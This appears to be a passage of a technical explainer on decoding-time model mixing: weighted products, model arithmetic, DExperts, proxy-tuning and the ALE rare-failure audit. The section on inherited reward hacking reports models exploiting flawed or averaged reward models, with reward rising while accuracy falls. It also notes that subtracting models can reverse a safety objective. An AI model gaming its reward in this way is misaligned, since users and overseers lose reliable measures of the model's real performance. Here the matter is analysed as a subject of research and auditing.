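*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) searches at each token for the next-token distribution that best balances a language model's own scores against a weighted sum of penalties, which can include Jensen–Shannon. When no formula gives that distribution, the software starts from a trial distribution and improves it over a few rounds, without running the model again. The paper applies this method to one model at a time. The same kind of solver could find c for a mixture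 at every token, because the vocabulary is finite, but it would optimise each token separately and miss whatever depends on the rest of the response.

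## What goes wrong when real models break the theorem's assumptions?

A mixture of imperfect models is often optimal for an objective other than the one the user asked for, though it seldom fails outright. This happens when the models started from different reference models, their training did not apply the intended penalty, or their rewards were flawed. Some of these problems are milder than the published theory suggests, and others are hard to detect from the models alone.

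### Models that started in different places

Suppose each model is the exact optimum for its reward, with the same β, but model i has its own reference model ρᵢ:

πᵢ(y) ∝ ρᵢ(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β)

The weighted product is then

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_M(y)^w_M ∝ [ρ₁(y)^w₁ × … × ρ_M(y)^w_M] × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + w_M r_M(y))/β)

The part in square brackets, once normalised, is a geometric mixture of the references. The rest of the expression has the same form as in the best model for a single reward. The product therefore still maximises the user's weighted reward, but with a penalty for moving away from this mixture.

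Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, proved the matching result for one reward and several references. Their proof uses the same algebra that shows the logarithmic pool is the closest distribution to all the models. They also note that the geometric mixture can produce only responses that every reference can produce.

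The effect appears in the three-response example if the second model starts from a reference that rarely gives B, while both rewards and the first reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) stay the same.

| Response | Second reference | Mixture with a shared reference | Mixture with different references |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.455 | 0.531 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.364 | 0.136 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.182 | 0.333 |

B is still the best compromise between the two rewards, but its probability falls by more than half because one reference seldom produced it.

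When the models come from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, every difference in their training data and writing habits enters the penalty in this way, even though nobody chose those differences to reflect a user's preferences. *When to Ensemble* (2025) reports that combining instruction-tuned models at every token substantially degraded long step-by-step answers, and that combining them only at selected tokens worked better. Part of the damage came from the models splitting the same text into different tokens, so the result does not isolate the effect of different reference models.

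### How training errors carry over

No training run reaches the exact optimum. Let pᵢ be the optimum for reward i and πᵢ the model that training produced, with one shared reference again. Shi and colleagues prove that

V* − V ≤ 2 × exp(C) × L

where

- V is the value of the mixture of trained models, and V* is the value of the mixture of exact optima;
- L is the largest difference between log πᵢ(y) and log pᵢ(y) for any model, prompt and response, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm;
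- C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref || πᵢ) and KL(π_ref || pᵢ) for every model and prompt.

The bound does not include the strength β because the proof defines value as expected reward divided by β, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying by β to convert to units of reward gives a bound of 2β × exp(C) × L.

The bound gives very little information about long text. An error of 0.01 nats changes a token's probability by about 1 per cent, but 200 such errors in the same direction give L = 2. If C is 5, the bound is then about 594, or 59 points of reward when β is 0.1. By comparison, the helpfulness scores of the three single-objective models in Shi and colleagues' dialogue experiment lie within three points of each other.

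L could easily be larger than 2, since it depends on the worst response. If the optimum gives a single token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a billion, that token adds 6.9 nats. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small because the penalty and early stopping keep models near the reference. But the training penalty measures the divergence in the other direction. If the reference gives two responses 0.5 each and tuning cuts one of them to one in a million, the divergence measured by the training penalty is 0.69, while C must be at least 6.2.

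The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. If every model's log-probabilities are within L of the optimum's, so is their weighted average, provided the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Normalising adds at most another L, so the two mixtures' log-probabilities differ by at most 2L. V* − V equals the KL divergence between these mixtures, so it is also at most 2L. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, tightens this bound to L²/2 when L is below 4.

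With L = 2, the limit falls from 594 to 2, which is 0.2 points of reward at β = 0.1. With L = 0.1, the limit is 0.005. Small training errors therefore do little harm to a mixture of whole responses. But nobody knows L for a real model, and neither version of the bound covers the further error from mixing token by token.

### A penalty that training does not apply

Even developers who set β may not be training with the penalty they intended. Training software cannot sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. PPO traditionally subtracts this estimate from the reward, while GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

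*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates of the KL penalty, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. When each batch of responses comes from the current model, only subtracting log(π/π_ref) from the reward gives the correct gradient, the direction in which training should change the parameters. If the same quantity is added to the loss instead, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, as if there were no penalty. GRPO's version gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref || π), at each token.

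For one-token answers, the forward-KL mixing rule would then be correct. For longer responses, GRPO's gradient also leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens, so neither rule is exact. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found incorrect gradients of this kind in widely used open-source projects. A published value of β is therefore weak evidence that a model meets the theorem's premise.

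*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point. Mixing might still work better without the penalty than the earlier worst-case example suggests. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on pass/fail rewards with no explicit penalty. Among the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning tended to find those close to the starting model in KL divergence.

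In the ideal case, the model closest to the reference model that always passes a test is the reference restricted to passing responses. Multiplying two such models gives the reference restricted to responses that pass both tests, which many users would be happy with. But any positive weights give the same result, so the user can no longer adjust the balance. If no response passes both tests, the product is zero everywhere, and the output of real models depends on the tiny probabilities that remain after training.

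### Models tuned on examples

Many public models come from supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example responses without using an explicit reward. To include these models, Shi and colleagues assume that this training implicitly maximises some reward with a reverse KL penalty. The assumption always holds in the literal sense, because any model is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), but it is useful only if that reward measures something the user wants.

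Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards the distribution of its examples. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem with a loop 90 per cent of the time and with recursion 10 per cent of the time, and the examples use each method half the time. A model that matches the examples has an implied reward 2.2β higher for recursion than for loops, even if all the programs work. β is also arbitrary, because the training used no penalty, and a weight of 0.7 on such a model therefore has no definite meaning in terms of reward.

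Some evidence suggests that the implied reward is useful. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. Li, Vu and colleagues also recovered token-by-token rewards from fine-tuned models, and further training with those rewards made the models better at following instructions. *GFT* (2026) derives supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Its derivation uses only the likelihood of the examples and includes no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

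Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which lacks this penalty, can end arbitrarily far from the starting model. They tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing older skills. In a mixture, a model that has lost a skill can block correct answers from the others.

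*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. It describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. Both divergences are measured from the best possible model for the task, not from the reference model, so the use of supervised fine-tuning is not a reason to choose the forward-KL mixing rule.

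The choice of training examples may matter more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model matched the other's balance of new and old skills. A model fine-tuned on a penalised model's responses may therefore be reasonable to include in a mixture.

### Inherited reward hacking

The theorem applies to the rewards used in training, including their errors. If each of these rewards equals the true reward for its objective plus an error eᵢ, the mixture maximises the weighted sum of the true rewards plus w₁e₁ + … + w_M e_M, minus the penalty. Karmakar and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that steer one model with reward models, where any pattern that a reward model overrates gains probability until the output collapses onto it.

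Because the weights sum to one, an error that all the rewards share passes into the mixture in full. If every reward model overrates long answers by one point, so does the weighted sum. An error in only one reward shrinks in proportion to its weight, but it can still have a large effect. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.3, a one-point error multiplies the overrated response's probability relative to other responses by about 20.

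Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much pooling can help on yes/no questions when models make related mistakes. Suppose each model's log-odds for the right answer average 1 across questions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the software always picks the answer that an equally weighted pool prefers. Their formula gives these accuracies:

| Number of models | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
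|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| No limit | 100% | 92% |

Models tuned from one reference probably belong nearer the right-hand column. The theorem requires a shared reference, but sharing one also makes the models more likely to make the same mistakes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but the guarantee depends on how close the average comes to the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where the average was not close enough. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that four models from different families gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

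*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested three types of reward model designed to resist reward hacking. All three scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones, and training with PPO increased the bias in every case. One of the three was made by averaging the parameters of several reward models.

These experiments trained models or selected responses using a combined or hardened reward, whereas mixing combines models after each has been trained on its own reward. A mixture can therefore suppress a trick that one model learned if the other model's training discouraged it. If the other model's training didn't affect the trick, its probability in that model stays at the reference level, and mixing only dilutes the trick. For example, if one model makes a flattering opening 100 times more likely than in the reference model and the other leaves its probability unchanged, an equal-weight mixture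 still makes it about 10 times more likely.

### Responses that training rarely covered

Mixing relies on the ratio πᵢ/π_ref to recover the reward, but training determines this ratio only for responses like those it used. DPO's loss, for example, includes only the responses in its training pairs. Training still changes the probabilities of other responses, because the same network parameters determine them all, but these changes may have little to do with quality.

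Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well such ratios rank responses. From each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained two reward models on the same data. One used the ratio, and the other read a score from the network's internal representation. The ratio was usually less accurate on new responses similar to the training data, and on paraphrased or translated ones. It did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects.

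The weakness has been traced to particular tokens. Raising the ratio for one response can leave it unchanged, or lower it, for a differently worded response with the same meaning. A 70/30 mixture may therefore balance its objectives differently depending on how a response is phrased.

A correct ratio does not guarantee a usable mixture either. In another of their experiments, models learned to recognise a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The ratio ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, but the models never generated a valid route. Mixing several such models would hardly help, because each would give valid routes almost no probability.

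Nonnegative weights that sum to 1 limit the damage from badly estimated ratios. Before normalisation, the weighted product never exceeds the weighted average of the models' probabilities, so a response that all the models consider very unlikely usually stays unlikely. Negative weights remove this protection. With weights of 5 and −4, if the second model gives a token a tenth of the probability it should, the token's score before normalisation is 10,000 times too high.

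### Mixing three TÜLU models

In a 2024 experiment, Shi and colleagues broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once by mixing three models from the open TÜLU 2 family. The coding model has 7 billion parameters and was trained with supervised fine-tuning. The other two have 13 billion parameters and were trained with DPO, one on Anthropic's dialogue data for safety and the other on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, for general quality. Because the models differ in size, the three cannot all share a reference model, though they do share a tokenizer.

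The tests were BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM (school mathematics), ToxiGen (toxic output, where lower is better) and Codex@1 (the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt). The table gives the weights for the coding, safety and quality models, in that order.

| Model or weights | Codex@1 | BBH | GSM | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7B | 41.68 | 49.1 | 33 | 5 |
| Safety, 13B | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 |
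| Quality, 13B | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 55 | 49 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 |

All three mixtures beat every single model on BBH, so mixing can work well outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not predict this gain, because it is about rewards, not accuracy. The gain more likely comes from the models making different mistakes, which a product can suppress. On coding, however, the equal-weight mixture did worse than each of the three models alone, and about half as well as the coding model.

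Shi and colleagues highlight the last row, where the mixture improves on the coding model alone by 7.9 to 33.3 per cent on BBH, GSM and Codex@1. The 33.3 per cent improvement is in mathematics, where the coding model is by far the weakest of the three. The mixture's mathematics score is 11 per cent lower than the best single model's and below that of both 13B models. On BBH, the mixture still beats the best single model by 7.2 per cent.

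The 8.3 per cent coding improvement does hold against the best single model. But Codex@1 uses HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so the gain is about six problems and could be chance. Shi and colleagues tried only three sets of weights, which they say they did not pick carefully, and the table gives no results on tasks held back from the comparison.

Mixing only the coding and safety models gave coding scores of 28.66, 36.59 and 43.29 at three settings, which seem to correspond to weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the coding model. If so, this pair scored higher with a quarter of the weight on the coding model than the three-way mixture did with a third, which scored 21.95. Adding the quality model seems to have made the code worse, even though, on its own, it codes slightly better than the safety model.

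## What can formulas over several models do that a weighted product cannot?

A weighted product with positive weights can only balance behaviour that its models already show. Formulas that subtract, divide or compare models can push a model away from a style, favour tokens that any one model rates highly, include a classifier even though it has no next-token distribution, and apply the tuning of a small model to a large one. However, fewer of these formulas are optimal for a stated reward.

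*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) puts most of these formulas into one notation, called model arithmetic. In M − 0.6·M_toxic, for example, M is a language model and M_toxic is the same model prompted to write toxic text. A component can also be a separately tuned model or a classifier.

### From a formula to a distribution

At each token, a formula stands for a minimisation problem. Call the components' next-token distributions Q₁ to Qₙ. The software looks for the distribution P that minimises

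Σᵢ Σₜ P(t) × fᵢ(t) × log(P(t)/Qᵢ(t))

where t runs over the vocabulary. Without fᵢ(t), each inner sum would be KL(P || Qᵢ). The factor fᵢ(t) lets a component count more for some tokens than for others, and it can be negative. Write F for the total f₁(t) + … + fₙ(t). The theorem gives the solution as

P(t) ∝ exp[(f₁(t) log Q₁(t) + … + fₙ(t) log Qₙ(t)) / F]

provided that F is positive and the same for every token, and that no component gives any token zero probability.

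The proof is the same as for the logarithmic pool, except that F multiplies the final divergence. If F were negative, minimising the sum would mean maximising that divergence, which has no useful solution. So M − 0.6·M_toxic is a valid formula, because F is 0.4, but M − 1.2·M_toxic is not, because F is −0.2.

When each fᵢ is a plain number, Dekoninck and colleagues call the result a linear combination. Dividing by F makes the exponents add up to one whatever numbers the developer writes, so M + M_formal is an equal mixture with exponents of ½. In M − 0.6·M_toxic, the coefficients add up to 0.4, so the exponents are 1/0.4 = 2.5 and −0.6/0.4 = −1.5. This makes it hard to see from the formula how strong a subtraction is. Changing 0.6 to 0.9 makes the exponents 10 and −9, the weights at which the Zephyr-7B blend began to run its words together.

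### Classifiers, unions and intersections

A classifier C reads a text and returns the probability that it has some attribute, such as formality. To fit it into the theorem, Dekoninck and colleagues define a distribution Q_C in which each token's probability is proportional to the classifier's score for the text with that token added. The term λC then stands for

λ × (KL(P || Q_C) − KL(P || U))

where U gives every token the same probability. The P log P parts of the two divergences cancel, which leaves −λ times the expected value of log C, plus a constant. M + λC therefore gives P(t) ∝ M(t) × C(t)^λ. If M gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier scores the resulting texts 0.2 and 0.9, the combination at λ = 1 gives them 0.25 and 0.75. This is Bayes' rule, and an earlier method called FUDGE uses the same formula. Scoring every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so the software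 runs the classifier only on the most probable ones and gives the rest the score of the text so far.

The union operator uses weights that depend on the token, setting f₁ to 1 and f₂ to 0 wherever Q₁ is larger and the reverse elsewhere. F is then always 1, and the theorem gives P(t) ∝ max(Q₁(t), Q₂(t)). Swapping the two weights gives the intersection operator, P(t) ∝ min(Q₁(t), Q₂(t)). The maximum and minimum are the two extremes of the family of generalised means, derived from a different minimisation. The results for the lock-opening models with equal weights are as follows.

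| First token | Product | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.274 | 0.422 | 0.107 |
| Well | 0.452 | 0.155 | 0.787 |
| Sorry | 0.274 | 0.422 | 0.107 |

The union favours each model's most likely token over a compromise token that both models give moderate probability, while the intersection favours the compromise even more than the product does. Unions suit attributes that rarely occur together. When Dekoninck and colleagues combined a "human" prompt with an "alien" prompt and asked what a UFO is, the linear combination's answer sounded mostly human, while the union's sounded like an alien pretending to be a person.

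### Subtracting without damaging everything else

Plain subtraction changes the score of nearly every token. M − 0.6·M_toxic gives each token t a score of M(t) × (M(t)/M_toxic(t))^1.5, which lowers the scores of tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely and raises the scores of tokens that the prompt makes less likely. Many of the raised tokens have nothing to do with toxicity.

Dekoninck and colleagues instead subtract a union, using the formula M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M). Where M gives a token at least as much probability as M_toxic does, the union is M. The formula then becomes log M − 0.96 log M = 0.04 log M, and dividing by the total weight of 0.04 restores log M. Where M_toxic gives the token k times as much probability as M does, the same calculation gives M(t) × k^(−24). The next table shows each token's score as a multiple of its probability under M, before normalisation.

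| M_toxic's probability relative to M's | Plain subtraction | Subtracting the union |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.00000006 |

The union version works almost like a filter. It lowers a token's score only if the toxic prompt makes the token more likely, and a 20 per cent increase in probability is enough to cut the score to about 1.3 per cent of its original value. The formula doesn't account for why a token became more likely, so it also nearly eliminates harmless words that the toxic prompt favours.

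To test the formulas, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a politics forum on 4chan. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the replies for toxicity. The researchers also measured the replies' perplexity under the unmodified model. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable under that model. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity.

| Formula | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
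|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.288 / 13.46 | 0.264 / 22.90 | 0.269 / 19.77 |
| M + C | 0.234 / 14.71 | 0.212 / 24.36 | 0.241 / 20.57 |
| M − 0.6·M_toxic | 0.208 / 12.73 | 0.183 / 32.38 | 0.190 / 23.07 |
| M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M) | 0.201 / 11.08 | 0.170 / 22.87 | 0.193 / 19.67 |
| M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M) + 0.04·C | 0.172 / 11.40 | 0.148 / 23.93 | 0.174 / 20.33 |

The union alone reduces toxicity barely more than plain subtraction does, and on MPT-7b it does slightly worse. Its clearer advantage is that it disturbs the model less. On Pythia-12b, plain subtraction raises perplexity by more than 40 per cent, while the union leaves it unchanged. Where perplexity falls below the unmodified model's, as with Llama, the replies are more predictable but not necessarily better written. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the union's replies on Llama in 40 per cent of cases and plain subtraction's in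 38 per cent.

Adding the classifier brings a larger drop. Dividing its coefficient of 0.04 by the total weight of 0.04 gives an exponent of one, the same as in M + C. The best formula therefore adds a full-strength classifier to a full-strength filter. A similar test, where models had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, gave the same pattern on Llama. Plain subtraction and the union scored 0.398 and 0.393 for positive sentiment, and the union with a classifier scored 0.466.

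### Prompted copies as components

Most of these formulas need only one set of model parameters, because their components are a single model given different prompts. In a second experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues built two long formulas from components with prompts such as "happy", "simple" and "formal", plus a classifier for educational content. They ran the formulas on 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, changing one coefficient at a time, and measured each attribute with a public classifier.

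Every attribute increased smoothly with its share of the total weight, most of them roughly linearly. The exception was sports, which was balanced against a general "helpful" prompt and rose sharply only once its relative strength passed one, where the helpful prompt's coefficient turned negative. The highest perplexity in any setting was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the prompted copies alone. These results support the claim that coefficients offer finer control than prompt wording, at least for surface qualities that a classifier can detect.

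*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompted copies of a model to serve several preferences at once. It treats β log(prompted/unprompted) as a stand-in for each preference's reward. If this stand-in were accurate, the weighted product of the prompted copies would be the right answer, by the same theorem as for tuned models. MATO then multiplies this product by another copy, whose prompt lists all the preferences together. The exponents then add up to two, which makes the mixture more confident than its members. If every copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the result gives them 0.94 and 0.06. The theorem does not cover the extra copy, which Luo and colleagues add to keep the text stable.

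Luo and colleagues compared MATO with simpler methods on 945 questions, each with four preferences, and used GPT-4o as judge. With Qwen3-8B, MATO satisfied all four preferences in 75 per cent of responses, compared with 70 per cent for a single prompt that listed them. MATO also adjusts the weights while generating a response and refines each distribution in 80 further steps. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the full method satisfied all four preferences in 27 per cent of responses, and the version without these additions did so in 21 per cent. The single prompt did so in 19 per cent on that model, although the two tests used different numbers of questions. Mixing prompted copies therefore adds little quality to a well-written prompt, but it does give better control. When Luo and colleagues wrote the weights for helpfulness and humour into a prompt, the model followed them unevenly, while MATO's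 balance changed more steadily with the weights.

### Steering a large model with small ones

A prompt can only bring out what a model already knows how to do, so some formulas use tuned models instead. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a base model with an "expert" tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" tuned on undesirable text. In model arithmetic, their formula is

M + α(m⁺ − m⁻)

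where m⁺ is the expert and m⁻ the anti-expert. The coefficients always add up to one, so they are also the exponents. The software multiplies each token's probability by (m⁺(t)/m⁻(t))^α.

For the main test, they tuned copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had marked as toxic or non-toxic. GPT-2 Large then continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each. The unmodified model wrote something toxic at least once for 52 per cent of the prompts. With α = 2, this fell to 13 per cent, and perplexity rose from 25 to 32.

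Using the anti-expert alone gave something toxic for 19 per cent of the prompts and a perplexity of 52. This is probably because a model tuned on toxic comments learns the style of online comments as well as the toxicity, and subtracting it penalises both. Adding an expert tuned on harmless comments cancels most of the style penalty, because it has learned the same style. The expert alone still wrote something toxic for 46 per cent of the prompts, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two models.

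Before applying the expert and anti-expert, DExperts also removes every token outside the smallest set that holds 90 per cent of the base model's probability. This stops subtraction from promoting a token that is very unlikely under the base model just because it is even less likely under the anti-expert.

The experts can be much smaller than the model they steer. Experts based on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, but the text was less fluent. The large experts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, for which OpenAI's interface showed only the 100 most probable tokens.

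Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same formula to imitate ordinary tuning. (Alisa Liu is the first author of both papers; the Zephyr-7B experiments were by Tianlin Liu and colleagues.) The expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning, and α is 1:

large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

They applied the difference between the chat and untuned versions of Llama 2 7B to the untuned 70B model.

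| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic output (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models on average, and 91 per cent for the 13B models. The untuned model is an easy baseline, though, because it barely follows instructions and the developer already has the 7B chat model. If the gap is measured from the 7B chat model instead, proxy-tuning closes 70 per cent of it on AlpacaFarm, 31 per cent in mathematics and 27 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. The most striking result is that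 proxy-tuning beats direct tuning on the written answers. Direct tuning may make a model forget some facts by changing its parameters, which proxy-tuning leaves unchanged.

The method works less well when the small model is a specialist. With a 7B coding model as the expert, the steered 13B and 70B models did worse than the 7B model alone in three of four comparisons. The formula can be rearranged as small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned), so it adds the difference between a large and a small general model to the specialist. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining adds little to a model already specialised in code.

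### A version for several objectives

Shi and colleagues connect proxy-tuning to rewards. Suppose that tuning the small model maximised a reward r with a reverse KL penalty. The ratio of the small tuned model to the untuned one is then proportional to exp(r/β), and multiplying the large model by it gives

large(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

up to normalisation. This is the best model for r when the large untuned model is the reference. For several objectives, they tune one small model for each and raise each ratio to its preference weight. The weights add up to one, so the small untuned model appears once in the denominator:

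π(y) ∝ [large(y) / small(y)] × small₁(y)^w₁ × … × small_k(y)^w_k

Suppose the helpful and harmless models from the lock-opening example are small models whose logits, combined 70/30, are 2.1, 2.0 and 0.9 for "Sure", "Well" and "Sorry". Subtracting the small untuned model's logits of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5 gives differences of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. Adding these to a large model's logits of 1.0, 2.5 and 1.5 raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.14 to 0.25 and lowers that of "Sorry" from 0.23 to 0.13. "Well" remains the most likely first word because its logit in the large model is much higher than the other two.

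The formula requires every small model to have the same starting point, the same β and the same vocabulary as the large model. The ratios must also predict reward well on text that the large model writes, which may be quite different from the small models' training text. The Llama 2 chat models do not strictly meet the first assumption about tuning, because they were trained on supervised examples before human preferences. Shi and colleagues give the multi-objective formula without testing it.

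Applying it token by token causes a further error. For one objective, the divergence correction is

D(s, t) = Σ large(c | s, t) × small tuned(c | s, t) / small untuned(c | s, t)

summed over continuations c. If the large model equals the small untuned one, D is exactly 1 and token-level proxy-tuning is exact. Otherwise, D measures how well the large model's likely continuations would score on the small models' implied reward. Suppose that after some token, the small untuned model gives two continuations 0.5 each, tuning changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, and the large model already gives them 0.9 and 0.1. D is then 1.64, so the token deserves 64 per cent more weight than the token-level rule gives it, relative to a token after which all three models agree. The rule underrates beginnings that the large model can finish well.

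### Reasoning and auditing since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have used the same difference to transfer reasoning skills. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-32B as the large model and, as the expert, a 1.5B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the combination averaged 42.5, compared with 35.0 for the large model alone and 33.1 for the small model alone. It closed 45 per cent of the gap between the large model and a 32B model tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30 per cent of the gap to one tuned on 800,000.

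This is the strongest of the recent results on steering, because long reasoning depends on many connected steps, whereas earlier uses mostly changed style. But the gains are uneven. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the combination scored 19.2 and the small model alone 18.8. Zhang and colleagues also improved models from other families by matching similar tokens between vocabularies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this matching by combining predictions for bytes, and used a pair of 1B OLMo models to improve Llama 3.1 8B. *RAST* (2025) uses the same formula to transfer the effect of reinforcement learning.

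As the earlier test of negative weights showed, subtraction can also reverse a safety objective. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this to audit models whose failures are too rare to count easily. One of their models had learned to write code that takes the same time to compare secret tokens whatever the tokens are, but in rare cases it wrote an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak the secret. Confirming the failure rate by direct sampling took hundreds of thousands of responses.

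ALE instead amplifies the difference between the untuned and tuned models until failures are common, counts them, and extrapolates back to the real model. It calculates the slope for this extrapolation from the failing responses. For each token in a failing response, it takes the logit difference for that token and subtracts the average difference over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. The sum of these values over the response is the rate at which its log-probability changes with the strength of amplification. Averaging these sums over all failures gives the slope of the log failure rate.

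Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled responses to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000. It relies on the log failure rate following a nearly straight line, which they observed but the formula does not guarantee. The estimates' accuracy is still good evidence that logit differences predictably affect whole responses over a wide range of strengths.

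The difference between a tuned and an untuned model's logits also contains changes that nobody meant to transfer. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared tuned and untuned models on ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose logits had risen most often. Models tuned on documents about baking cakes gave higher logits to "cake" and related words even in unrelated passages. This helps auditors find out what a model learned, but adding such a difference to a large model to steer it makes the same stray words more likely. Kocher and colleagues also point out that strong amplification makes text incoherent, which is why their method examines the differences without generating text from them.

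### Which formulas maximise a stated reward?

Model arithmetic's theorem shows that each next-token distribution minimises a weighted sum of divergences. The theorem does not involve rewards, so it cannot show that M − 0.96·union(M_toxic, M) produces the least toxic or most useful responses. For some formulas, a reward can be derived from how the component models were trained.

Unions and intersections are an example. Take two models that are optimal for r₁ and r₂ under the same reference and β, with normalising totals Z₁ and Z₂. The larger of their probabilities for a response is

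π_ref(y) × exp(max(r₁(y)/β − log Z₁, r₂(y)/β − log Z₂))

so their union is the best model for whichever reward is larger, after shifting each by its own constant. The intersection is the best model for whichever is smaller. In the example with responses A, B and C, the intersection gives the compromise B a probability of 0.535, compared with 0.364 for the product and 0.212 for the union. An intersection may therefore suit a user who cares most about the objective that a response serves worst.

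| Formula | Reward it maximises, minus a KL penalty | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted product | Weighted sum of the training rewards | Shared reference and β |
| Union or intersection of tuned models | Larger or smaller of the shifted rewards | Shared reference and β |
| M + λC | log C, with β = 1/λ | The classifier scores finished responses |
| Proxy-tuning | The small model's training reward | The small model's tuning used a reverse KL penalty |
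| Multi-objective proxy-tuning | Weighted sum of the small models' rewards | The same, with a shared starting point and β |
| Subtracting a prompted model | None stated in advance | – |

These results all apply to whole responses. Combining the models token by token gives different results, especially for unions. A token-level union can take "Sorry" from the harmless model and then a list of steps from the helpful one, producing a response that neither model would be likely to write.

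The last row of the table is a heuristic. Plain subtraction of M_toxic produces a model that, like any other, is optimal for some reward, in this case −1.5 × log(M_toxic/M) when β = 1. That reward measures toxicity only if the toxic prompt changes nothing else, and a prompt usually changes tone, vocabulary and subject too. DExperts has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since its two experts share a style but differ in topic. Its strength of α = 2 came from comparing toxicity and fluency at several settings, and a developer who uses such a formula with another model would have to repeat that comparison.

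## Can reward or value models stand in for separately aligned models?

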